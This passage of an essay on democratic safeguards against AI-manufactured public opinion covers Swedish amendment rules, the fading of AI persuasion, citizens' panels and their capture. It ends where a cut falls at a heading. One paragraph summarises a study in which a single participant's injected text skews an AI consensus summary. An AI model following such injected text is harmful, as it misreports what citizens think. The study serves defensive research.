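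Until April 2027, each decision needs only a simple majority of the members who vote. According to the student association S-studenter (2024), the proposal must also reach the chamber at least nine months before the election. That period starts when the proposal is submitted, so the two votes can be less than nine months apart. The Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026) records that members first approved those amendments on 20 May 2026 and gave final approval on 11 November, which would have left 175 days for any support manufactured for the first vote to fade.

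The election between the votes is an imprecise check, because voters choose parties on every issue at once. The public could turn against an amendment and still re-elect the parties behind it for their tax policy. Sweden also allows a referendum on the amendment itself. Under Legislationline's *The Instrument of Government of Sweden*, a tenth of the members of parliament can propose one within fifteen days of the first decision, and the votes of a third are enough to force it. The referendum is held on election day and can only block the amendment, which happens if most of those taking part vote against it and they also number more than half of the valid votes cast in the election.

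A delay before the second vote doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it to reflect. Brandt (2026), in *The severe attacks on the Swedish constitution the last week*, complains that the final votes of November 2026 were held while the parties were still negotiating over who would govern, and that this contest crowded out debate about the powers the new government would have. Brandt is a critic of the amendments writing in a personal newsletter, but the timing is a matter of record. When a second vote comes soon after an election, journalists and parties have much else to think about.

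On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag made its own rule stricter, as set out in its *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2026). From 1 April 2027, the first decision will need the votes of at least half of all members and the second at least two thirds, or 175 and then 233 votes in a chamber of 349. Under the Swedish government's bill, the first decision must also normally come at least four months before election day. ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy* presents the reform as a response to democratic backsliding elsewhere in Europe.

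The new rule suits the problem because it will require a ruler to win a supermajority in the later vote, after a burst of persuasion has had time to fade. The reform passed under the old rule, in two votes thirteen months apart. Five parties alone supplied 243 votes in the second, enough to meet the new requirement. The Sweden Democrats voted against it. It is hard to tell from the count whether the other parties were, in Elster's terms, binding themselves or a rival.

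### How long AI persuasion lasts

How much a second vote adds depends on how quickly manufactured support fades. Few researchers have followed people for long after a conversation with a persuasive AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month, depending on the set of conversations.

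Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported a longer follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 they resurveyed 2,782 people, a median of ten months after those people had discussed a British policy with an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point agreement scale to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor the human fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not the follow-up.

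Velez and colleagues, whose main experiment concerned a universal basic income, also ran a smaller test about social media. They told a chatbot either to argue for social media or to give a balanced account of it, then measured opinions seven times. The effects below are in standard deviations, which express a shift relative to how widely people's answers vary.

| Weeks after the first measurement | Effect | Share of the first effect left |
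|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 | 0.060 | 35% |
| 9 | 0.027 | 16% |

Each effect has a standard error of about 0.04, so the apparent recovery in week seven is probably noise, and the true effect at nine weeks could be zero or as large as the estimate at five weeks.

The individual questions behind these averages are more interesting for anyone who wants to win a vote. People who had heard the favourable case became less likely to think scientists agree social media is harmful, and more than half of that change remained after eight weeks. But the chatbot never detectably changed support for banning social media for under-16s.

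Some effects fade much sooner. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had Democrats talk to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans immediately rose by 0.46 standard deviations, but a week later the difference was only 0.05. Warmth towards a group differs from support for a policy, and may depend more on mood.

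Together, the two Hackenburg studies suggest that the AI's effect on opinion fades quickly at first and then slowly. The earlier study found about 40 percent of the effect left after one month, and the later study found a seventh left after ten. At the first month's rate of decline, only about a hundredth of 1 percent would be left after ten months. Both findings fit if the effect shrinks by about 60 percent in the first month and by about 11 percent a month after that. Perhaps people soon forget most of what the AI told them, while a minority absorb an argument into their settled view of the subject.

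That curve joins points from different experiments and could be wrong. The 2025 figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o. The 2026 study used several newer models, all told to argue with as much information as possible, and their effects may have faded more slowly from the start. The ten-month figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 percent of the original effect. Only repeated measurements of the same people could show the curve's shape, and those of Velez and colleagues are too noisy. A steady decline through their three-week figure would leave 24 percent of the effect after eight weeks and 20 percent after nine. They found 35 and 16 percent, which fits either a steady decline or a slow tail.

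A change in the average rating on an agreement scale also doesn't translate directly into a change in vote share. Suppose 20 voters in 100 rate a policy at 49, a campaign moves each of them to 51, and people vote for the policy if they rate it above 50. The average rating rises by 0.4 points, while support rises by 20 percentage points. A campaign that made existing supporters more enthusiastic could raise the average a lot without gaining a vote. In the basic-income experiment, one open conversation moved people by about 12 percent of the length of the scale but shifted a hypothetical ballot by 21 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether votes gained this way fade at the same rate as ratings, but the calculations below assume that they do.

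### One campaign or many

Suppose 45 percent of the public truly supports a policy, approval requires 50 percent, and a campaign lifts support to 53 percent by the day of the vote. With 40 percent of the campaign's effect left after a month, support falls to about 48 percent. With a seventh left after ten months, it falls to about 46 percent. The policy passes the first vote but would fail a second vote held at either point.

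A ruler could try to win both votes with one large campaign. To still have 5 extra points after ten months, the ruler would need to add 35 at the start, bringing support to 80 percent. If the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the shift, that campaign would cost 49 times as much as one that adds the 5 points needed for a single vote.

Campaigning twice is far cheaper. The ruler adds 5 points before the first vote, keeps 0.7 of a point until the second, and then adds only another 4.3. The total cost is about 1.7 times that of winning one vote. For a ruler who would gain 1 from the policy, persuasion becomes worthwhile once k, which measures how expensive persuasion is, falls below about 230, compared with 400 for a single vote. Under a two-thirds rule, k would have to fall to about 21. Against a ruler who repeats the campaign, a second vote at the same threshold therefore adds much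 less protection than a two-thirds rule does.

The ruler might also never stop campaigning, in which case no waiting period would be long enough for the effect to wear off. Suppose a campaign delivers the same dose of persuasion every month and 40 percent of the accumulated effect survives each month. A month after the first dose, 0.4 of a dose is left. The second dose raises that to 1.4, of which 0.56 is left a month later. The low point just before each new dose keeps rising, to 0.62 and then 0.65, and settles at 0.4/(1 − 0.4), which is two thirds of a dose. The high point just after each dose settles at 1.67 doses.

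If the slow tail is real, the build-up could be even greater. If 60 percent of each dose fades in the first month and the rest then shrinks by 11 percent a month, the low point would eventually settle at about 3.6 doses.

Both calculations assume that the effects of repeated persuasion add up, and the little evidence on this is discouraging for the ruler. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot occasionally slip arguments about a basic income into conversations over eight weeks, and found no clear increase in its effect from week to week. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The arguments were short, though, typically about 50 words in a longer conversation about something else. It is unclear whether repeating a full-length argument every month would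 have a cumulative effect or just bore people.

The ruler needs to campaign continuously only if the date of the second vote is unknown. If 40 percent of the effect survives each month, keeping at least 5 extra points at all times would mean adding 12.5 points in the first month and 7.5 in every month after that. Ten months of this would cost about 26 times as much as winning one vote. Smaller weekly campaigns would reduce that to about four times, because cost rises with the square of the shift and small shifts are therefore very cheap, but this is still more than the cost of preparing for two known dates. A country that wanted a second vote to give more protection could let opponents choose the date within a fixed period, or draw it by lot. Under Sweden's election calendar, everyone knows the approximate date years ahead.

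### When a running cost matters

Delay makes a ruler bear the cost of persuasion repeatedly instead of once. This matters to a ruler for whom persuasion was barely worthwhile, but makes little difference to one whose costs are low. At k = 10, starting from 45 percent support, winning one vote costs 0.025 and winning two costs 0.043, against a gain of 1, so a government willing to bear the cost of winning one vote will also bear the cost of winning two.

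Repeating a campaign takes more than money, because some methods of persuasion work only once. A forged recording is useless after it has been exposed, and a government cannot count on another bombing in the week of the second vote. A ruler who relied on such methods may be unable to repeat the campaign, even if the first one cost nothing. Delay therefore protects best against support that depends on a lie or a shock, and worst against arguments that a machine can generate again.

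People's attention is scarce as well. Hackenburg and colleagues followed effects for ten months, but the participants were paid to take part in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. AI makes it cheap to supply millions of such conversations, but it doesn't make voters sit through them, let alone do so again before a second vote. Repetition also gives people more chances to notice the persuasion. Velez and colleagues found that users exposed to covert arguments were somewhat more likely to think the chatbot biased and less inclined to keep using it.

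An honest government also has to persuade people twice, since persuasion by humans fades at least as quickly as persuasion by AI in the only long comparison available. But it should have more help. If the case for a new hospital rests on sound evidence, doctors and newspapers will keep making it after the minister stops, renewing support without further effort from the government. Manufactured support depends on the ruler, who has to keep working to maintain it. This is the best reason to think that a delay can help distinguish the two kinds of support, although it fails if the ruler also controls the newspapers.

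The fading of persuasion also weakens Kunievsky's prediction that rulers will divide the public in advance. In the earlier example of a ruler with a 59 percent majority, the best precautionary shift drops from 3 points to about 0.6 if only a seventh of it survives until the next decision. Rulers who can persuade the public cheaply would do better to wait and campaign when they need the votes.

### Emergencies and repeal

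Some decisions can't wait for a second vote. A government facing an epidemic or a failing power grid may need new powers within days, and people could die while it waits for an election. Constitutions with slow procedures therefore also need a fast one. That procedure is an obvious target for abuse, because a ruler whose campaign relies on fear has every reason to call the situation an emergency.

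Sweden adopted new rules for emergency powers in November 2026. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026) explains that a qualified majority of members will be able to give the government special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis, and that the Riksdag can withdraw those powers at any time. Brandt puts the required majority at three quarters of those voting. If the government clearly cannot wait for the vote, it may issue regulations first, but they last for at most three months and it must submit them to the Riksdag within a week.

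This tests support after the decision instead of before it. A vote within a week is a weak test of manufactured support, because the panic or campaign that produced the support may still be near its height. The three-month limit is more useful because, if persuasion about policy fades as the AI experiments suggest, only about a third of its effect would be left when the government had to win approval again or let the rules lapse.

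Delay does most harm when it protects a decision that should never have passed. Suppose the Riksdag had adopted one of its November 2026 amendments because of manufactured support that soon faded. Repeal would also need two decisions with an election between them, and the next regular election is not until September 2030. An early election could shorten the wait, but the government that benefits from the amendment would have little reason to call one. The stricter rule will also apply by then, so opponents would need 233 votes to undo an amendment that had needed only a simple majority. McGinnis and Rappaport defend entrenchment on the grounds that repeal should have to pass the same test as enactment, but that defence would not apply here.

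Dropping the delay for every repeal would make old protections easier to repeal too, such as the right to a fair trial. A compromise would be to make new amendments easy to repeal for their first few years and hard to repeal after that. Long-standing rights would keep their protection, while a ruler who had manufactured support for a new amendment would have to maintain that support throughout those years. Sincere reforms would also be easy to repeal during this period, which could be a serious drawback for a new right that people need to rely on immediately.

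## The case for citizens chosen by lot, and how they could be captured

A second vote returns the question to the same public, which the ruler may still be influencing. Sortition instead puts it to a small sample of that public, chosen by lot and usually meeting as a minipublic. Supporters hope the members will see through a campaign that convinced their neighbours. Critics worry that whoever organises the minipublic could influence its members as easily as the campaign influenced everyone else.

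### What random selection does by itself

Random selection copies the public's opinions, including those a ruler has engineered. If a campaign has persuaded 60 percent of the public to back a policy, a random panel of 100 will have a majority in favour about 97 percent of the time, and a panel of 500 almost always will. A panel of 25 will have one only about 85 percent of the time, but this doesn't protect against engineered opinion, because the smaller panel differs from the public by chance and would reject a policy with the same level of sincere support just as often.

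Any protection must therefore come from deliberation, from isolating the members, or from terms too short for lobbyists to exploit. Suppose a campaign has raised public support for a policy from 45 percent to 60. If deliberation removes half of the campaign's effect, average support on the panel falls to 52.5 percent, and a panel of 100 still approves the policy about two times in three. Deliberation has to remove roughly two thirds of the effect before the panel is as likely to reject the policy as to approve it.

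Even if deliberation removes the whole effect, a panel of 100 will approve the policy about 13 percent of the time by chance. A government that could commission five panels and publicise only the most favourable would have about an even chance of an endorsement. These figures assume that members decide independently. In practice they influence one another, so chance probably matters more.

Most real panels are also smaller than 100, usually around 70 members or fewer, according to DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations*. On a panel of 70, the share of members who hold an opinion can be 12 percentage points above or below the share of the public who hold it.

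### Why supporters expect panels to do better

The American philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues in *Against Elections* (2014) that voters know too little about what politicians do to hold them to account, which lets powerful interests capture elected governments. He proposes replacing the legislature with many single-issue bodies, each with 300 citizens chosen by lot. They would serve for three years and hear from experts before making law. They would need no campaign donations and could not seek re-election, so donors would lose their usual means of influencing lawmakers.

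Such bodies would also give their members a reason to pay attention. A voter gains almost nothing by checking a claim about farm subsidies, since one vote in millions hardly ever changes the result. A member of a 300-person body has a real chance of changing it and three years to study the subject. This answers part of Schumpeter's complaint that citizens put less effort into politics than into a game of bridge.

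In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore puts large assemblies chosen by lot at the centre of government and keeps them open to ideas from the wider public. She thinks that a group whose members approach problems in different ways can often outperform a group of abler people who think alike, and that a lottery is a good way to find people who differ. But this works best when people make different mistakes. A successful propaganda campaign leads many people to make the same mistake, so an assembly chosen by lot afterwards has less of the variety her argument relies on.

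James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people, lets them deliberate, and surveys them again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to deliberate. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues accept that sceptics such as Schumpeter may be right about how voters behave now, but ask whether voters lack the ability to do better or just the right conditions.

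### A jury on a rainforest road

The most direct evidence that deliberation can undo manipulation comes from a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia. In 2000, its 12 members spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest, a World Heritage area. Campaigners on one side said erosion from the road was ruining the coral reefs below, while those on the other said remote communities needed it for access. Niemeyer (2004), in *Deliberation in the wilderness*, argued that such symbolic claims had divided people who mostly shared a concern for the environment.

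Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, describe how the researchers measured the jurors' views. Before and after the four days, each juror sorted 42 statements about the road from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranked five options for its future. The jurors' first choices changed as follows:

| Option | First choices before | First choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Pave the road | 2 | 0 |
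| Cover it in gravel | 1 | 0 |
| Stabilise the steep slopes | 4 | 2 |
| Leave it as it is | 3 | 3 |
| Close it and restore the land | 2 | 7 |

Seven of the 12 had ranked closing the road last at the start, and none did at the end.

The jurors turned against the best-known argument on each side, which suggests that the environmentalists had not simply won them over. On a scale from −4 to 4, average agreement that the road was permanently damaging the reefs fell from 1.4 to −0.8, and agreement that the road was important for quick access fell from 0.5 to −0.67. The jurors moved towards closing the road because they had become more worried that it would open the forest to development and had learned that the communities could use an existing inland route.

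*The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (Niemeyer 2011) uses this jury and a second case to argue that deliberation corrects opinions distorted by manipulation or by too much attention to symbolic issues. On this account, the jurors' basic values changed little, but deliberation brought the policies they said they wanted back into line with those values. The Queensland results fit this account well, but the jury had only 12 members, there was no separate control group, and the researchers had to judge which opinions were distorted. Rival campaigners had also been attacking each other's claims for years, which may have made it easier for the jury to doubt both sides.

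Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, looked for the same effect in 19 forums. They compared every pair of members in each forum to see whether people who agreed about the considerations also agreed about what to do. From this they calculated an index of how consistently the group reasoned, where 1 is perfect consistency and random answers would score near 0. The Queensland jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, and the index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In a Swedish study, it rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys.

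A rising index means that a group is reasoning more consistently, but a manipulated panel could also become very consistent if its members had absorbed a single slanted account of the issue. Niemeyer and colleagues think this is unlikely when members hear from several sides. They are probably right about the forums they studied, but an organiser who wanted to capture a panel would make sure that its members heard only one.

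Whether discussion itself helps is also disputed. The Equality by Lot blog post *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) cites research on the Queensland jury to argue that members need only balanced evidence. It adds that talking to one another makes them less independent, so one person's mistake can spread through the group. Niemeyer and colleagues find that formal deliberation has at least as strong an effect as information, although the two are hard to separate. If the blog post is right, a panel would not need discussion or facilitators, but whoever chose the evidence would have even more power.

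### A weekend in Dallas

America in One Room was a much larger experiment. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. They met in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who held different views. A committee whose members held a similar range of views had checked the briefing materials for balance. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same surveys without attending.

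Fishkin, Siu and colleagues analysed the immediate effects in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Democrats and Republicans began extremely divided on 26 of the 47 proposals, and their average positions moved closer together on 20 of those. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration questions and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

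Fishkin and colleagues then followed both groups for over a year. The table shows participants' average views on the 26 divisive proposals, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
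| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About a third of the overall shift in opinion after deliberation remained ten months later, and even that seems to disappear when compared with the control group. In the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, about a seventh of an AI's effect on opinion remained after a median of ten months. The two results are on different scales, but opinions formed through deliberation do not seem to last much longer than those produced by a persuasive chatbot. It would therefore be hard to use a cooling-off period to tell the two kinds of opinion apart.

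Fishkin and colleagues reply that a panel's advice is useful if given while the arguments are fresh, even if members later drift back to their earlier views. That is a fair defence of using a panel to make a recommendation, but it means that deliberation gives members little lasting protection against the next campaign.

Effects on voting lasted longer. Just before the 2020 presidential election, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by about 4 points, while the participants favoured him by 28. Participants had been slightly more liberal from the start. But when Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict how people with given views and backgrounds would vote, Biden's support among participants with middling views was still higher than predicted. They think that the weekend made people more politically engaged and that the other party might have gained in a different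 election.

Nobody measured how far manipulation had shaped the participants' original opinions, so the experiment cannot show that deliberation corrected its effects. It does show that a carefully balanced weekend of deliberation can move opinion a long way, at least for a while. A ruler who could secretly bias such a weekend would therefore have a powerful way to shift participants' opinions.

### Who might capture a panel

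Capturing a panel means making it serve a private or ruling faction. Junius (2025), in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, gives reasons why a panel might be harder to capture than a parliament. Panel members have no campaigns to fund and no political careers to protect. They are also roughly equal in status, so a faction can't win them all over by winning over a party leader.

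The political theorists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick see the same freedom from elections as a weakness. Panel members can't be voted out for selling out the public, so they have no strong incentive to resist doing so. Lachlan Umbers adds that people who serve briefly are much less visible than politicians, which makes them harder to hold to account. A study of lower chambers in American states, cited by Junius, offers some support for this worry. It found that shorter term limits shifted power from legislators to organised interest groups. Legislators with less experience may have relied more on lobbyists, and citizens new to an issue would have even less experience.

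The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues that ordinary people deliberate well only with a lot of help, and that the facilitators, experts and officials who provide it can all steer them. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), he concludes that citizens chosen by lot would do better at overseeing officials than at making policy. Oversight often involves a narrow question, such as whether an official has broken a rule, which leaves less room for steering.

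Discussion leaders can affect the result. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) studied a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that assigned discussion leaders to groups at random. The groups' conclusions varied with who led them, although the leaders were supposed to be neutral. A ruler who could choose the discussion leaders would not need to bribe any citizens.

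It can be very hard to tell from the outcome whether an organiser has influenced a panel. *Understanding Deliberative Citizens* (Niemeyer, Ayirtman and Hartz-Karp, 2013) studied a one-day forum at which about 200 residents considered what to do with an ageing bridge in Fremantle, Western Australia. The state's roads department had identified the bridge's safety and engineering problems and drew up the six options for the forum to rank. Its staff also served on a small team that condensed the groups' comments into themes during the day. By the end, participants cared less about the bridge's heritage and more about safety, and preferred options they thought would make the bridge safer.

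The department may well have been right, as the bridge was past its expected life and awkward for ships and cyclists. Participants also heard from speakers on its heritage and its meaning to Aboriginal people, and their rankings changed little overall. But the result doesn't show whether a fair process revealed a real danger or a biased one exaggerated it.

### The permanent dialogue in East Belgium

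Junius looked for these weaknesses in a panel with closer ties to power than most. The German-speaking Community of Belgium, the country's smallest federal unit, set up a permanent citizens' dialogue in 2019, with a series of Citizens' Assemblies of 25 to 50 members chosen by lot. A Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members, also chosen by lot, sets the topics and appoints the experts and facilitators. A small Permanent Secretariat of civil servants organises the process. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the assembly's members and publicly justify rejecting any of them, but the Belgian constitution does not allow them to be binding.

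Junius interviewed 17 people between March and May 2023 about how capture could happen before, during and after an assembly. They were ten assembly members, four members of the Council, two of the dialogue's designers and one parliamentary official.

| Stage | Way in | What people described |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Choosing the topic | The Council decides, but often follows the Secretariat |
| During | Choosing experts | The Council has always accepted the Secretariat's list |
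| During | Running the discussion | A single private consultant facilitates |
| During | Approaching members | Members thought the others would outweigh anyone corrupt |
| After | Presenting to parliament | Mostly older, highly educated men turn up |
| After | Carrying out recommendations | The Secretariat checks progress because the Council asked it to |

The Secretariat has much more power than the designers intended, although nobody accused it of seeking that power. Council members meet once a month for a small fee. Several found it overwhelming to make big decisions in an unfamiliar setting and were glad to let experienced staff take over. One Secretariat official admitted that the Council might find it very difficult to notice if the Secretariat manipulated the choice of experts. The official was uncomfortable holding so much subtle power and was pleased that parliament was watching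 too.

One check did work. Participants and academic observers complained that an early facilitator was steering the discussion, and the facilitator was replaced after a meeting to hear all sides. Junius concludes that panels are safer when several bodies can watch and restrain one another. That seems right, but members treated the episode as a poor match between the facilitator and the group, and most had never considered that a facilitator might be corrupt. They reacted because the steering was obvious enough to annoy them, so a more skilful facilitator might have steered them without their noticing.

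Other safeguards are less certain. The Council can ask parliament's governing bureau to exclude a member who has a conflict of interest, but it had never done so. The duty to justify a rejection matters only if someone reads the justification, and even the local media rarely cover the recommendations. Officials also complained that many recommendations were so vague that carrying them out would require officials to make political choices of their own.

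These interviews show where capture might be possible, but Junius does not claim that it has happened. The 17 interviewees were a convenience sample, and any who had tried to capture the dialogue would have had good reason not to say so. East Belgium is also an unusually small and trusting community. One Council member said that most of its politicians were people "like you and me". A national panel deciding on a wealthy industry's taxes would attract far more determined lobbying.

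The assembly's voting rule protects it against groups that want to push a recommendation through, but not against groups that want to block one. Members adopt recommendations by consensus or by a four-fifths majority. If a campaign has persuaded 60 percent of the public and deliberation changes nobody's mind, a panel of 25 has only about a 3 percent chance of reaching four fifths. But six members can block any recommendation, so a group that wants to keep the law as it is has to win over very few people.

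### Tampering with the draw

A ruler could also try to influence who gets onto the panel. Organisers usually invite people at random, then choose a panel from those who volunteer, using quotas to match the population on traits such as age and education. Few people accept, so a campaign can change the pool by persuading a small share of those invited to volunteer. Suppose half of those invited support a policy, and a campaign urges them to volunteer. If 6 percent of supporters accept but only 3 percent of opponents do, two thirds of the volunteers will be supporters. A panel of 100 drawn from them will almost certainly start with a majority in favour, and quotas for age and education may do nothing to correct this.

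Quotas can even help a campaign whose supporters are willing to lie. Suppose a panel of 100 reserves 20 places for people without a degree. Only 40 such people volunteer, while 800 graduates compete for the other 80 places. If 40 of those graduates belong to a campaign, they can expect about four places, or ten if they all claim to have no degree.

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), by the computer scientist Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, found that a widely used selection method is highly vulnerable to this kind of lie. The method makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. To do this, it has to favour people with rare combinations of characteristics, so volunteers gain by claiming to have one. Flanigan and colleagues designed alternative methods under which a liar gains less as the number of volunteers grows. Organisers could also check ages and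 addresses against official records. They can't check opinions this way, so a quota for people with particular views would be easy to abuse.

### AI inside the panel

Some organisers want to use AI to help more people deliberate. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* tests whether an AI-assisted online moderator can produce some of the effects of a face-to-face Deliberative Poll. If it can, deliberation could become cheap enough to run in thousands of groups. That would reduce the role of luck and make it much harder to bribe enough participants to change the result. But a ruler who could alter the moderator's instructions could steer every group at once, which would be very difficult with thousands of human facilitators. To detect this, outsiders would need to inspect the software and the records of what it did.

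AI can also summarise what a group thinks, as the roads department's team did in Fremantle. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested whether one participant could skew such a summary. They gave AI models opinions about public policies that people in small groups in Britain had written, and asked for a statement of each group's consensus. They then replaced one person's opinion with text designed to manipulate the model, and checked whether the statement changed sides or became ambiguous.

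A single inserted text could often change the result, especially when the group was evenly divided. Gudiño and colleagues then added defences, screening out suspicious submissions and training the model to reflect the balance of opinion. These helped a lot when the group had a clear majority. They worked poorly for evenly divided groups, where the model sometimes reported agreement or disagreement that did not exist, even without an attack. The models were small, and more capable ones might be harder to manipulate.

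Kunievsky's model predicts that a ruler will create this kind of evenly divided public when persuasion is cheap. If the prediction is right, AI summaries would be least reliable where people most needed an honest account of public opinion. A simple safeguard is to have the group vote on the summary before anyone else relies on it. People may miss a subtle change of emphasis, but they are likely to notice if a summary reverses their conclusion.

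### Persuading a hundred people or ten million

A panel is a much smaller target than an electorate. In a country with 10 million voters, raising support from 45 to 50 percent means persuading 500,000 people. On a panel of 100 with 45 members in favour, a ruler needs only six more for a majority. The money needed to spend $1 on each of those 500,000 voters would provide over $80,000 for each of the six. That would pay for a long private conversation with a persuasive AI, or for a personal favour. Kunievsky's cost formula leaves out this difference because it depends on the share of people who change their minds, not the number.

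But organisers can shield a panel of 100 people, which they could not do for an electorate of 10 million. They can draw the members shortly before the panel meets, keep their names secret, and punish anyone who tries to contact them. Until the draw, a ruler doesn't know whom to target and has to persuade the public at large, and afterwards the ruler can reach the members only through the organisers. If the organisers are honest, secrecy and isolation therefore remove most of the advantage that a small panel gives the ruler.

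Isolation does little to change the opinions that members bring with them. If a campaign raised support from 45 to 60 percent and 40 percent of that effect survived after a month, average support on an isolated panel would still be 51 percent. Very little of the effect would fade over a weekend, so a panel that met for only that long would have to rely almost entirely on deliberation to undo it.

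Citizens who serve longer have more time to deliberate but are harder to isolate. Nobody could hide 300 lawmakers from lobbyists for the three years that Guerrero proposes. A panel that meets for four days is easier to isolate, but its members have little time to find their own sources and must rely on the evidence they are given. An organiser can reduce this dependence by letting opposing groups choose some of the witnesses and letting members call others, which gives members a better chance of hearing what one side would have left out.

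### Advice or decision

An advisory panel can affect the outcome only if other people listen to it. Suiter, Muradova and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Deliberation*, tested the effect of hearing from a panel before Ireland's 2018 referendum on blasphemy, which followed recommendations by a citizens' assembly. People who received information about the panel and its findings knew more about the policy afterwards. Those who read the panel's statements for and against the change also felt more empathy for the other side. This is encouraging, but the researchers gave participants the statements to read, whereas most panels have to compete for attention with parties and campaigns that are much better at getting it.

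Suppose a campaign has raised support for a policy from 45 to 53 percent, and an advisory panel then comes out against it. To defeat the policy, more than three in eight of the people the campaign won over must change their minds, assuming nobody else does. If only a quarter of them hear about the panel, the policy passes even if the panel convinces everyone who hears about it. The ruler may also tell the public that the panel was biased. An advisory panel is therefore weakest against a ruler who dominates the news, although it may help a great deal where journalists and opposition parties can publicise its reasons.

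A binding panel avoids this problem because it doesn't have to persuade the public. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to it for that reason. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?* (2017), she argues that its supporters rely on two conflicting claims. They say that a panel is a "mirror" of the people, since its members are a random sample, and that deliberation is a "filter" that improves the members' judgment.

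Lafont sees no reason for a panel to mirror the people if its right to decide comes from the filter, meaning the better judgment its members reach by deliberating. Experts might decide better, and so might a panel that included foreigners or, like a trial jury, left out people with a personal stake. Asking everyone else to accept the panel's decision would then be a more egalitarian version of blind deference to experts. If the panel's right to decide comes instead from mirroring the public, its better judgment is irrelevant, and its members resemble the public less as deliberation changes their minds.

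Manufactured consent makes this objection harder to avoid. A panel provides protection only when it rejects something the public has been persuaded to support, and in those cases most people have the least reason to see its decision as their own. The organisers could reply that people would agree if they had deliberated too, but this is a weak answer because people have only the organisers' word for it, and any ruler could say the same about a captured panel.

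Supporters can reply that a persuaded public does not really govern itself either. In the Queensland case, closing the road on the jury's advice might have served people's own values better than following an opinion poll. This reply is strongest when outsiders can check what the panel heard and why it changed its mind. Lafont herself supports panels that challenge majority opinion and start a public debate, because they give other citizens reasons and leave the decision to them.

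Binding power may also make panels reason less well. Niemeyer and colleagues found that on complex issues, expecting to affect policy directly could impede a group's reasoning, unless its members had first spent time agreeing on how to work together. They suggest that people close to power start acting strategically. In British Columbia, the citizens' assembly that designed a new voting system in 2004 pressed its members towards the end to join a consensus, so that its proposal would do better in the referendum.

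A binding panel therefore needs another check. One option is to require agreement from two panels with separate organisers. If each has a 13 percent chance of approving a manufactured proposal by luck, the chance that both will is under 2 percent, and a ruler would have to capture both sets of organisers to be sure of winning. This rule would also block more good proposals. If 55 percent of people would support a proposal after deliberating, a single panel of 100 approves it about 82 percent of the time, but two such panels both approve it only about 67 percent of the time.

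Another option is to require approval from both a panel and the public. A ruler who had manipulated the public or captured the panel would still have to win over the other. This is probably the best protection against a ruler who wants change. But it gives an industry that opposes change two chances to block it, and the panel would be by far the cheaper of the two to buy.

A panel could instead have the power to require a second public vote on a policy that had won the first, with the panel's reasons printed on the ballot. Voters would then be certain to see those reasons, and they would still make the final decision. A captured panel could delay a good policy for a few months, but it could not block it permanently or pass a bad one.

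## How far AI moves political opinion outside experiments

Thresholds, delays and citizens' panels can all block good policies along with bad ones. Whether they are worth having despite this depends partly on how easily AI lets a ruler change public opinion. In paid experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot changes people's opinions a lot. The few measurements from ordinary life show much smaller effects, largely because people rarely give a chatbot the chance to argue with them.

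### What a short conversation can do

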